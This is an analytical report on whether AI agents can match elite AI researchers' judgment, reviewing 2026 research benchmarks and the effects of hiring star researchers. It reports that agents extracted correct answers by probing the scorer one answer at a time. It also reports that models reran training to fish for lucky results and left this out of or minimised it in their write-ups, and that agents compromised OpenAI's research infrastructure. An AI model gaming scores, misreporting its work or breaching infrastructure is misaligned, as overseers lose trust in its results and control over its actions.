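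Labs avoid most of this cost by testing on small models, which works only if the results predict what happens in large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. An agent that ranked ideas by their results on small models might discard the design, but someone who understood why it should improve with scale could save it. Davidson thinks such algorithms would probably do little to slow automated research, given his guess about how companies measure their progress.

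Judgment helps only when earlier results can guide the choice of what to try next. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares research to searching a landscape for its best point when testing each location takes substantial resources. If the landscape is random, earlier tests give no guidance about where to look next, so AI can't help and progress depends on the number of tests. By the same logic, an elite researcher would do no better than anyone else. But if the landscape has a hidden structure, a searcher who understands it can skip most of the bad locations.

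The lasting differences between physicists suggest that research has some structure, since nobody could choose consistently well if the payoffs of research choices were random. But agents could learn that structure too, and Anthropic has begun comparing how its models and its researchers choose the next research step. An agent that chose experiments as well as the best researcher would save just as many chips, and every team at the lab could use it at once.

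## Whether AI systems can supply research judgment

AI systems already make good research decisions when a test can quickly and cheaply show which of two attempts worked better. Much of what elite researchers decide is harder to score, because the result arrives months later, costs millions of dollars to obtain, or is a matter of opinion. In tests published in 2026, AI usually beat the people it faced on easily scored research and usually fell short on other research. Both patterns had exceptions, and the human competition was much stronger in some tests than in others.

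### Research with a clear score

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by how much of a gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (trained model − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

Each term is a test score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

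The contest was uneven. The people tuned methods that others had published, while the agents could invent their own. The agents also worked for a total of 800 hours, about seven times what two people put in over seven eight-hour days. They could submit answers for scoring without limit, and some found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

The agents' methods also transferred poorly. Their best one still worked on math and coding problems, but another worked on math and failed on coding. One method had recovered 78% of the gap, but when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they hadn't found the right way to draw out the larger model's own judgments, so this single failure doesn't prove that the method can't work at scale.

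How much taste the agents needed is also debatable. They did better when people gave each one a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without such directions, they soon converged on a few popular ideas. Wen and colleagues wonder whether such problems require taste at all or just a diverse set of attempts, since a crude idea may work better than an elegant one and the agents have the resources to test both.

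In a larger study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was tested with about 30 minutes of training on one chip and then scored. For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on them. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the problems.

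The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took them 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20%.

However, the researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high by chance. The best of four human ideas, roughly the number submitted per problem, would be about 1 standard error too high. Luck probably exaggerates the agents' lead, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because their methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

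In the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others, which is a more direct test of taste. The two sets did about equally well, so on these problems an experienced researcher's choice of where to begin added nothing measurable. However, the agents were free to drop the researcher's idea if something else worked better.

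Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what frontier labs do. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive against a frontier lab's own staff, but Sonnet was optimizing for that audit, while Anthropic's staff also had to make the model good at everything else.

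### Records, published results and proofs

Other tests compare agents with the best human results. One uses a contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* started 18 models from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps and gave them no internet access. The human record was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 got to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the record, and Opus 5 came second with 54%.

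None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and most models found similar ideas. The stronger models were better at running experiments. They repeated a test when the result was borderline and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker models dropped a family of ideas after one bad run, or mistook their own bugs for evidence that an idea had failed. Knowing which results to trust is part of research taste, so the best models seem to have some. Prime Intellect isn't convinced that methods found this way would help in training large models.

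Google's ScientistTwo system attempted 107 problems from recent papers at leading conferences. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* that it beat the best published human result on 86 of them, by 25% on average. The comparison is demanding, but the papers had already supplied the problem, the measure of success and a result to aim for.

Two AI reviewers also rated ScientistTwo's papers higher than the average accepted conference paper. These ratings are much weaker evidence than the 86 wins. One of the reviewers was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on it alone.

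Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can have original ideas. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), writing in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* just after the news came out, mentions that the proof came via Claude and is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. There was no known proof to copy, so AI can do more than repeat what people have already found.

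But mathematicians chose that problem long ago, and a system working in Lean can discard a failed attempt without human help. A computer can check a proof, but it can't judge whether the theorem was worth proving. METR faces this difficulty in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). The number of new mathematics papers has doubled in some areas in less than a year, but METR finds it hard to put a value on AI's contribution to them.

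### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than picking a problem, such as deciding what to try after a puzzling result. Anthropic found 129 moments from January to March 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a detour that set the project back. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

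The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. This doesn't mean that Claude now makes better decisions than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. If you look only at the researcher's mistakes, the model will choose well in 80% of those cases and seem far better. A test that looked only at the model's mistakes would favor the researcher just as much.

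In November 2025, the best model's suggestions were about as good as choices that had already turned out badly. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses it to track models over time. The test is better suited to that, because every model faced the same moments. The sample is small, and each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out.

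### The claim that AI has better taste than experts

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites P-Zero Research for the much stronger claim that AI has overtaken human experts at directing its own research and that this ability is doubling every three months. The same figures appear in *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, which measures something narrower.

*TasteVal* gives a model a fixed research problem. The model designs experiments one at a time and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Every model uses the same coding agent, so none can score well just by being good at coding. There are eight tasks, and work on each stops after 40 hours of H100 chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four experts also attempted the tasks, at least two per task, and the best expert attempt on each is the baseline.

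Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it would need less than half the compute to match that baseline. Given the interval, the model was probably better than the baseline, though possibly only slightly. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

The claim is therefore well supported if it means that AI is good at designing and interpreting experiments on a given problem, but people chose all eight problems, so it is wrong to say that AI directs its own research. P-Zero referred to "experimental research taste", and the claim became broader as people repeated it.

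The three-month doubling time also depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and much faster after that, while final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The multiplier can rise much more than the score when extra compute brings little improvement. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 20 hours of chip time and 63 after 40. A model that scores 63 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, but its score is only 5% higher than the expert's at 20 hours. The multiplier would matter to a lab short of chips, but a lab that wants a result nobody else can reach would care more about the final score.

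### Finding a new method without being shown it

AI did badly on Epoch AI's InnovationEval, even though the test has a clear score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper that introduced it.

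Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying older methods.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. A lab that handed projects to these agents would need people who could tell a real improvement from a lucky one.

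Owen and Bye then tried newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt it and scored highest of the models, but still fell short of the original. So besides lacking ideas, the agents struggled to make a good idea work even when they knew it.

InnovationEval covers only one problem, and it favors people by comparing agents with a successful human discovery. Anthropic's 129 moments favored AI instead, because they were cases in which people had done badly. The agents in InnovationEval couldn't match the human discovery, but most research teams given 3,000 chip-hours probably couldn't have either, so the result doesn't show how these agents compare with a typical researcher.

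### Answering an open question

Many research questions have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then had that paper's authors review the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. One paper was about controlling a chatbot's personality, the other about detecting when new data differ too much from a model's training data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus a budget for chips.

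The authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand hadn't expected. Their early hypotheses were also much like those the human authors had started with.

The agents struggled when experiments failed. They rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and settled for whatever was left. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped heavily with those the human authors made later. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else.

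These failures involve judgment more directly than most. The agents couldn't tell when a test was too weak to settle a question or when to abandon an approach and start again, both of which experienced researchers are supposed to be good at.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach. Cong Lu, who co-created an earlier automated research system called AI Scientist, told *Nature* that a more tightly constrained setup would easily fix some of the problems (*AI isn't ready to research itself*, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues did repeat one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and they saw nearly all the same failures.

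Both models are now several months old, and newer ones may do better. Some evidence suggests that the weakness extends beyond research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

Even the shadow evaluations started from a question people had chosen. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had agents choose the question too, and they produced five complete papers. AI reviewers rated the papers favorably or as borderline for a workshop, a less selective venue than a main conference, but gave them low marks for novelty and generality. No human reviewers checked those ratings. The kind of research also changed with the one or two sentences that set the area, so a person still had a slight influence on its direction.

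### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

A lab could also use AI to choose among ideas that people or other agents have proposed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A model then had to identify which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

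Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Other researchers matched them an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 is behind the humans but only just distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Being good at carrying out tasks may therefore not make a model good at judging proposals.

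The comparison somewhat favors the researchers. They discussed the cases with one another, which the models did not do, and before that discussion they agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only the cases in which researchers felt confident after the discussion and gave clearly different scores.

More importantly, nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures only agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. If two researchers are each right 87% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree about 77% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with either of them only 87% of the time. If the researchers share a mistaken preference, a model with better judgment would score worse for disagreeing with them.

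Hall and Myers compared AI with a top researcher, though in political science. For SnyderBench, they asked models to propose a study of American politics and compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, who once advised Hall. Doctoral candidates and AI graders, who didn't know which study came from a model, picked the one with the more convincing design and the one that would teach us more.

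Hall and Myers had graders compare AI models' research questions and study designs with Snyder's. GPT-4's designs beat his only 9% of the time, but almost all new frontier models since January 2026 have beaten him on design. The graders still mostly preferred his questions. The models had some help, because Hall and Myers had shown them summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. No one has run the studies the models proposed.

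The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, so it is hard to say what the models lack. The models may have poor taste in questions, or the graders may have been responding to something other than quality. Designs are easier to assess, because whether a design is flawed does not depend on the reader's interest in the subject.

### Typical experts and the best ones

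AI's effect on elite researchers' pay depends on which researchers it outperforms. A system that outperforms a typical expert could replace many researchers without affecting the few whom labs compete to hire. The table sorts the tests by the strength of the human comparison and by how easily the work can be scored.

| Human comparison | Easily scored | Poorly scored |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that turned out badly | None | Anthropic's next steps: AI ahead |
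| Typical experts, or the best of a few | Weak-to-strong, alignment failures and *TasteVal*: AI ahead | *TASTE*: AI behind |
| Strong finished work | ScientistTwo: AI mostly ahead. Training contest: AI close behind. InnovationEval: AI far behind | Shadow evaluations: AI far behind. SnyderBench: AI ahead on designs, behind on questions |

None of these tests compares AI with a frontier lab's best researchers on the same problem with the same chips, but *TasteVal* allows a rough guess at how they would compare. About three experts attempted each task, and the best of three people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the median. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.55, as in the AI Futures Project's model, the best of three is about 1.45 times as good as the median expert. A multiplier of 2.3 would then put Opus 5.5 at about 3.3 times the median (2.3 × 1.45), a level that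 about one expert in 300 reaches.

The estimate is very uncertain. At the low end of the confidence interval, about one expert in eight would be as good as Opus 5.5, and at the high end Opus 5.5 would be better than the best of 1,000. The 1.55 figure is also partly a guess, and the experts who took part may not resemble the staff of a frontier lab. Still, AI may already be nearly as good as an elite researcher on small experiments where the problem is supplied. If that holds for the large experiments on which labs spend most, AI would soon do much of what these researchers are paid for at low cost.

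### Whether a research direction can be scored

AI systems' research judgment seems to improve fastest where outcomes can be scored. A score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a lab can train a model directly on the decisions it wants the model to make. A score also lets agents try hundreds of ideas and keep the best, which makes up for mediocre choices. But part of the pattern may come from how we measure judgment. Any progress in choosing good research questions would be hard to detect, because the people grading the questions disagree.

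InnovationEval shows that giving agents a score to improve isn't enough. The training contest and the alignment study rewarded many small improvements with familiar methods, while InnovationEval required one discovery that would beat an already strong method. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental. If so, agents could take over most of it while remaining poor at discovery, and elite researchers would matter mainly for the rare ideas that start new lines of research.

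A lab could in principle score directions too, by recording who proposed each one and whether it led to a better model, but there are few directions to score. Suppose one researcher's directions succeed 30% of the time and another's 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the lab would need results from about 290 directions chosen by each. At ten large projects a year for each researcher, that would take 29 years. An agent testing methods that each need 30 minutes on one chip could test 290 in six days.

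Labs could look for a substitute that gives faster feedback, such as AI reviewers. In the shadow evaluations, these reviewers noticed most of the flaws that the authors later found. If they can tell good research from bad, a lab could reward agents for satisfying them. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so their study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one. Human reviewers aren't a dependable standard either. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

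Small experiments could also substitute for research judgment. If they predicted how a direction would turn out at full scale, agents could try hundreds of directions and a lab would have less need for anyone's taste. The half-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that small experiments can mislead, although the later work on Opus 4.8 went much better.

The difficulty of scoring research directions only partly protects elite researchers. It makes their hardest skill, choosing those directions, slow to automate, but it also means that a lab can't easily confirm they have that skill. If a lab gave an AI system control over some of its large projects, it might not learn for years whether the system chose better than its best people. Until then, the lab would have to decide who sets the direction largely on trust.

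## What research leaders add, and whether hired stars changed their firms

Besides setting the direction, a research leader divides compute between projects, ends failing ones, attracts good people, coordinates teams and answers for the results. Someone with excellent research taste may be bad at several of these tasks.

### What a leader does besides research

The value of dividing compute well depends on how much projects suffer from having less of it. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute for two projects, and each project's results grow with the square root of the compute it gets. The first project is twice as promising, so if it gets x units,

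results = 2√x + √(100 − x)

The best split gives the first project 80 units, for a result of 22.4. An even split gives 21.2, or 5% less. A leader who mistakenly gives the 80 units to the weaker project gets 17.9, or 20% less than the best. So when projects can run on fewer chips, a leader who splits the chips evenly does nearly as well as one with excellent judgment. Good judgment matters more when projects can't shrink, as with a final training run that needs most of a cluster for weeks.

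Ending projects early can save a lot of money, but ending a good one by mistake can lose more than the savings can replace. Suppose ten projects cost $50 million each and eight will fail. A leader who ends four of the failures halfway through saves $100 million, a fifth of the budget. If she also ends one of the two good projects halfway through, she saves $125 million but loses half the lab's successes. Spent on new projects with the same odds, that $125 million would produce only about half a success on average.

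Leaders also affect who joins. 智能涌现 quotes a recruiter who tells researchers abroad that they may be one of several hundred top people at OpenAI but could run the whole effort at a large Chinese firm. One ByteDance researcher turned down a competitor because the job combined work on unrelated parts of image models. He told the caller to try again once the company had fixed its organization.

It is unclear whether the leader must be an outstanding researcher. ByteDance's founder spent eight months persuading Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of research at Google DeepMind, to run its model team. Wu's predecessor had worked mainly on search, advertising and recommendations, and 智能涌现 concludes that a lab needs a head who has trained large models. Meta instead chose Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman, who had run companies and were not known for research.

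### What happened to star analysts who changed employers

Wall Street provides better evidence on how much a star's performance depends on the firm. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stock analysts study companies and advise investors on whether to buy their shares. The study counted analysts as stars if professional investors surveyed by *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in their industry. Fewer than 5% of analysts qualified in 1996.

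Analysts are a good test of whether performance depends on the firm, because those who switch banks usually stay in the same city and keep the same industry and clients. In the year after a move, 46% of star analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. Yet 85% of the people interviewed on Wall Street said that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the firm.

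Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that performance fell most among analysts who went to a weaker firm and among those who went alone. Analysts who moved between similar firms did worse for two years. Those who joined a stronger firm or brought teammates along showed no significant decline.

Part of the decline might have happened anyway, because a top-ranked analyst can only keep that rank or fall, and some may leave just after their peak. Analysts who ended up at weaker banks may also have already been in decline. The rankings partly measure the firm too, since a bank with good salespeople gets its analysts' work to more of the investors who vote.

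Still, even a modest drop in performance after a move would matter for AI labs. By the estimate based on the AI Futures Project's model, the best 50 of 1,000 researchers are about 30% better than the next 50. If moving reduced their performance by 20%, they would be only about 4% better than the next 50 who had not moved (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). A lab might then do better to keep its own very good researchers than to hire another lab's stars. The 20% figure comes from a different profession, so this is a rough illustration.

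Hiring a star was often bad for the bank as well. Its share price fell by 0.74% on average when it announced the hire, which cost investors about $24 million, while the analysts earned $2 million to $5 million a year. About 65% of the stars left within five years. IESE Insight, a business school's research digest, describes a related study in which the analysts already at the firm did worse after a star arrived because the newcomer used up resources they had relied on, which at a frontier lab would be compute.

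In 1987, Prudential Securities ran a hiring campaign a lot like Meta's. In five months it hired 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts, offering the highest pay on Wall Street without tying it to performance. It soon made losses, and by 1988 it had fired a quarter of the stars. But the stock market crash of October 1987 would have hurt any bank that expanded that year.

AI researchers may lose less by moving than analysts did. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* cites research on American football which found that whether a player's performance carried over depended on the nature of the job. Knowing which training methods work is useful at any lab with enough chips. 智能涌现 gives the example of Cheng Ye'an, who helped build Z.ai's models and then joined Moonshot AI. There he worked mainly on training the K3 model to code as an agent, which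 had been Z.ai's strength.

Most of Meta's recruits also made the kinds of move that hurt analysts' performance least. Several came from the same employer, and Meta had at least as many chips as most of the places they left. But even analysts who moved to a stronger firm did no better than before.

### How Meta's models ranked after the hiring

Meta released Llama 4, its last major model before the hiring, in April 2025. It then released no new model for a year, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*. The new lab's first product, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It was good at health questions and working with images, but weak at coding and agent tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that it scored 89.5% on a test of doctoral-level science questions, while the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 92.7% and 94.3%.

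Meta then released a better model almost every month. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, which shows Meta's distance from the leader over time. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the August scores from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, and the September scores from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The mid-October scores come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026), and the late-October scores from Artificial Analysis' announcement of a new version of the index (2026).

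| Date in 2026 | Meta's best model | Its score | Highest-scoring rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 43 | GPT-5.4 or better, at least 51 | At least 8 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 4 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |
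| Late October, new index | Muse Wonder Full | At most 50 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | At least 8 |

The firm sometimes changes the tests, so scores from different rows aren't always comparable. The September model was also available only to Meta's partners at first. But in September and mid-October only Anthropic's models scored higher than Meta's, a remarkable result for Meta, which had released nothing for a year.

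Two weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new index. The sixth-place model scored 50, so Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50. That put it at least seven points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had led by three points on the old index. The standard version of Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

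The new index relies more on tests with private questions or answers, which now make up 60% of the total. Labs can't easily train for a test they haven't seen, so Meta's earlier scores may have overstated how good its models were. The new index also gives weight to different skills, and Meta's models may instead be weaker at those. Muse Wonder Full still had the highest score of any model on one of the nine tests.

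Meta has done better with cheap models. Muse Ember matches Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on the index at about a third of the cost per task. Both models have the same input and output prices, so Muse Ember probably uses less text. That efficiency is a real research achievement. Meta loses this advantage at the high end, where Muse Wonder costs $6.95 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 and scores 11 points higher.

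Muse Spark 1.1 had a similar ranking among users in the summer. It came sixth on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

### Why nobody can say how much the stars contributed

Meta made several major changes at once. Meta AI Research's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a 14-month overhaul in which the company rebuilt its training systems from scratch. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data center that draws about a gigawatt of power, and started from a larger base model than before. Meta credits the larger base model with making Muse Wonder Full better at unfamiliar tasks. A larger base model takes more compute, which Meta could have bought without hiring star researchers.

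The stars' likely effect is also small compared with these changes. If research taste works like additional compute, having the best 50 researchers instead of the next 50 is like having 30% more compute. Meta's supply of chips almost certainly grew by much more than that over the period, so even a large contribution from the recruits would be impossible to detect in the scores.

Three of the recruits, Ruoming Pang, Jiahui Yu and Andrew Tulloch, had left or announced their departures before Muse Wonder came out. Their work may have contributed a lot to the model, or the model may have improved because of the people who stayed. The overhaul could also be the recruits' main achievement. If they insisted on rebuilding the training systems and Meta's previous staff would not have, the overhaul is part of what Meta paid for.

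Other labs caught up without such a campaign. In July, at least six companies had a model that scored above 50 on the index. Artificial Analysis reported that month that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was within three points of the leader, while Meta trailed the leader by nine. On the new index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, two points more than the standard Muse Wonder.

Meta's results fit the idea that hiring stars helped it return to the competition, but they are poor evidence that stars decide who leads. Meta offered record pay packages and had one of the world's largest data centers, but more than a year later it was still behind Anthropic and OpenAI on the hardest tests. It might have been further behind without the recruits.

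### OpenAI lost many stars, and DeepSeek had few

Several OpenAI researchers left for Meta in 2025, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports further departures early the next year. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left in the summer. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one point behind the leader on the new index, which suggests that individual stars were not decisive.

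OpenAI is a weak test of whether losing stars hurts a lab, because it also hired stars, including Noam Shazeer and Lilian Weng. It also kept its two research heads, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki. A 2025 profile summarized by OODA Loop describes how they share responsibility for keeping OpenAI ahead and balance research against products. OpenAI's record is consistent with the idea that a lab can replace most of its stars as long as its leaders stay, but one company isn't enough to establish that.

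Losing researchers may also matter less to OpenAI's business than to its models. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same Financial Times article, reprinted in The Irish Times, that OpenAI's advantage has shifted from research to the habits of ChatGPT's users. If she is right, a lab could fall behind in research for a while and still keep its customers.

Google had heavier losses among its top researchers, with Shazeer, John Jumper and Jeff Dean all leaving between June and August 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the new index on October 28, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But work on the model was probably well under way when they left, and the test of whether elite researchers are decisive allows a year or two for a difference to appear, so Google's models in 2027 and 2028 will be much better evidence.

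DeepSeek had few internationally known researchers when its models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. 智能涌现 says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai tend to have younger people in key positions. DeepSeek's rise shows that a lab can produce excellent research without hiring famous people, but some of DeepSeek's unknown researchers may have been as exceptional as the stars. Fame lags behind ability, and labs bid only for people whose ability they have noticed.

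DeepSeek has not kept up on the new index, where its best model scored 32 points and trailed the leader by 26. A lack of elite researchers could explain the gap, but DeepSeek also has fewer chips than its American rivals, and the model it entered is from its smaller Flash line. Moonshot scored 46, which suggests that a lab without a roster of global stars can get much closer to the leader.

### Which leadership tasks could pass to AI

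Coordination looks easier to automate than some of a leader's other tasks. An AI system could already help with it, because it can read every team's code, notes and results, which no human leader has time to do. It could flag when two teams are running the same experiment, or when one team's change will break another team's work.

AI could also help divide compute among projects by forecasting how much each would gain from more chips. The forecasts wouldn't have to be very accurate to be useful, since an equal split is often close to the best one. They would be least reliable for the largest runs, where a lab makes few decisions and learns slowly whether they were right.

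It is harder to predict whether AI systems would be better than people at ending failing projects. People often keep a project going because they started it or because their reputation depends on it, and an AI system has no career to protect. But in the shadow evaluations, agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. A system that ended projects that readily would save compute but miss the rare successes that justify the other projects.

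Human leaders will probably keep doing the recruiting for as long as labs compete for human researchers, because a researcher choosing between labs wants to know who she will work with and whether they will listen to her. But if agents do most of the work and a lab needs only a few dozen people, recruiting will become a smaller part of a leader's job.

### Better judgment and the right to decide

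People may keep a task because they do it better than AI, or because a person has to hold the authority. OpenAI combines these reasons when it says that people still set its research priorities, pick the ideas and results worth following up, and make the final call on scaling up, pausing or deploying a system. The difference would matter if an AI system became better at these tasks. The lab would probably let the system judge results, as it already lets agents fix broken experiments, but it would have good reason not to let the system decide whether to deploy itself. Setting priorities involves both skill and authority, because a lab has to predict what will work and choose what it wants.

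OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, added restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI could not sensibly have let the agents decide when to resume, however good their judgment, because their behavior had prompted the pause.

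The people making that decision needed to understand security and be willing to give up some progress, which doesn't take an elite researcher. Humans could therefore keep authority over such decisions for decades without giving labs a reason to pay a researcher $60 million a year.

One objection is that authority means little without technical understanding. If an AI system proposes a training run and the person in charge can't tell a good proposal from a dangerous one, her approval is a formality. To have real authority, she needs a lot of technical knowledge, and more as the systems improve.

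A lab can have several competent people check a proposal. Suppose an elite researcher would notice 80% of dangerous proposals and an ordinary researcher 60%. Three ordinary researchers whose mistakes are independent would together notice about 94% (1 − 0.4³). Rosen's superstar effect requires that quantity can't replace quality, but in checking proposals it often can. Three people who trained at the same labs may overlook the same things, which would make the gain smaller, but the remedy would be reviewers with different backgrounds rather than an elite researcher.

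Elite researchers may still be good candidates for these posts for another reason: staff may accept losing their compute more readily when the decision comes from someone whose research they admire. That advantage depends on having human staff, since agents don't need persuading.

Some of the authority may move outside the labs. OpenAI says the decision to proceed with self-improving AI must depend on informed democratic choices as well as on the company's ability to keep people in control. Voters and legislators, whose role doesn't depend on research taste, would then share in the decision.
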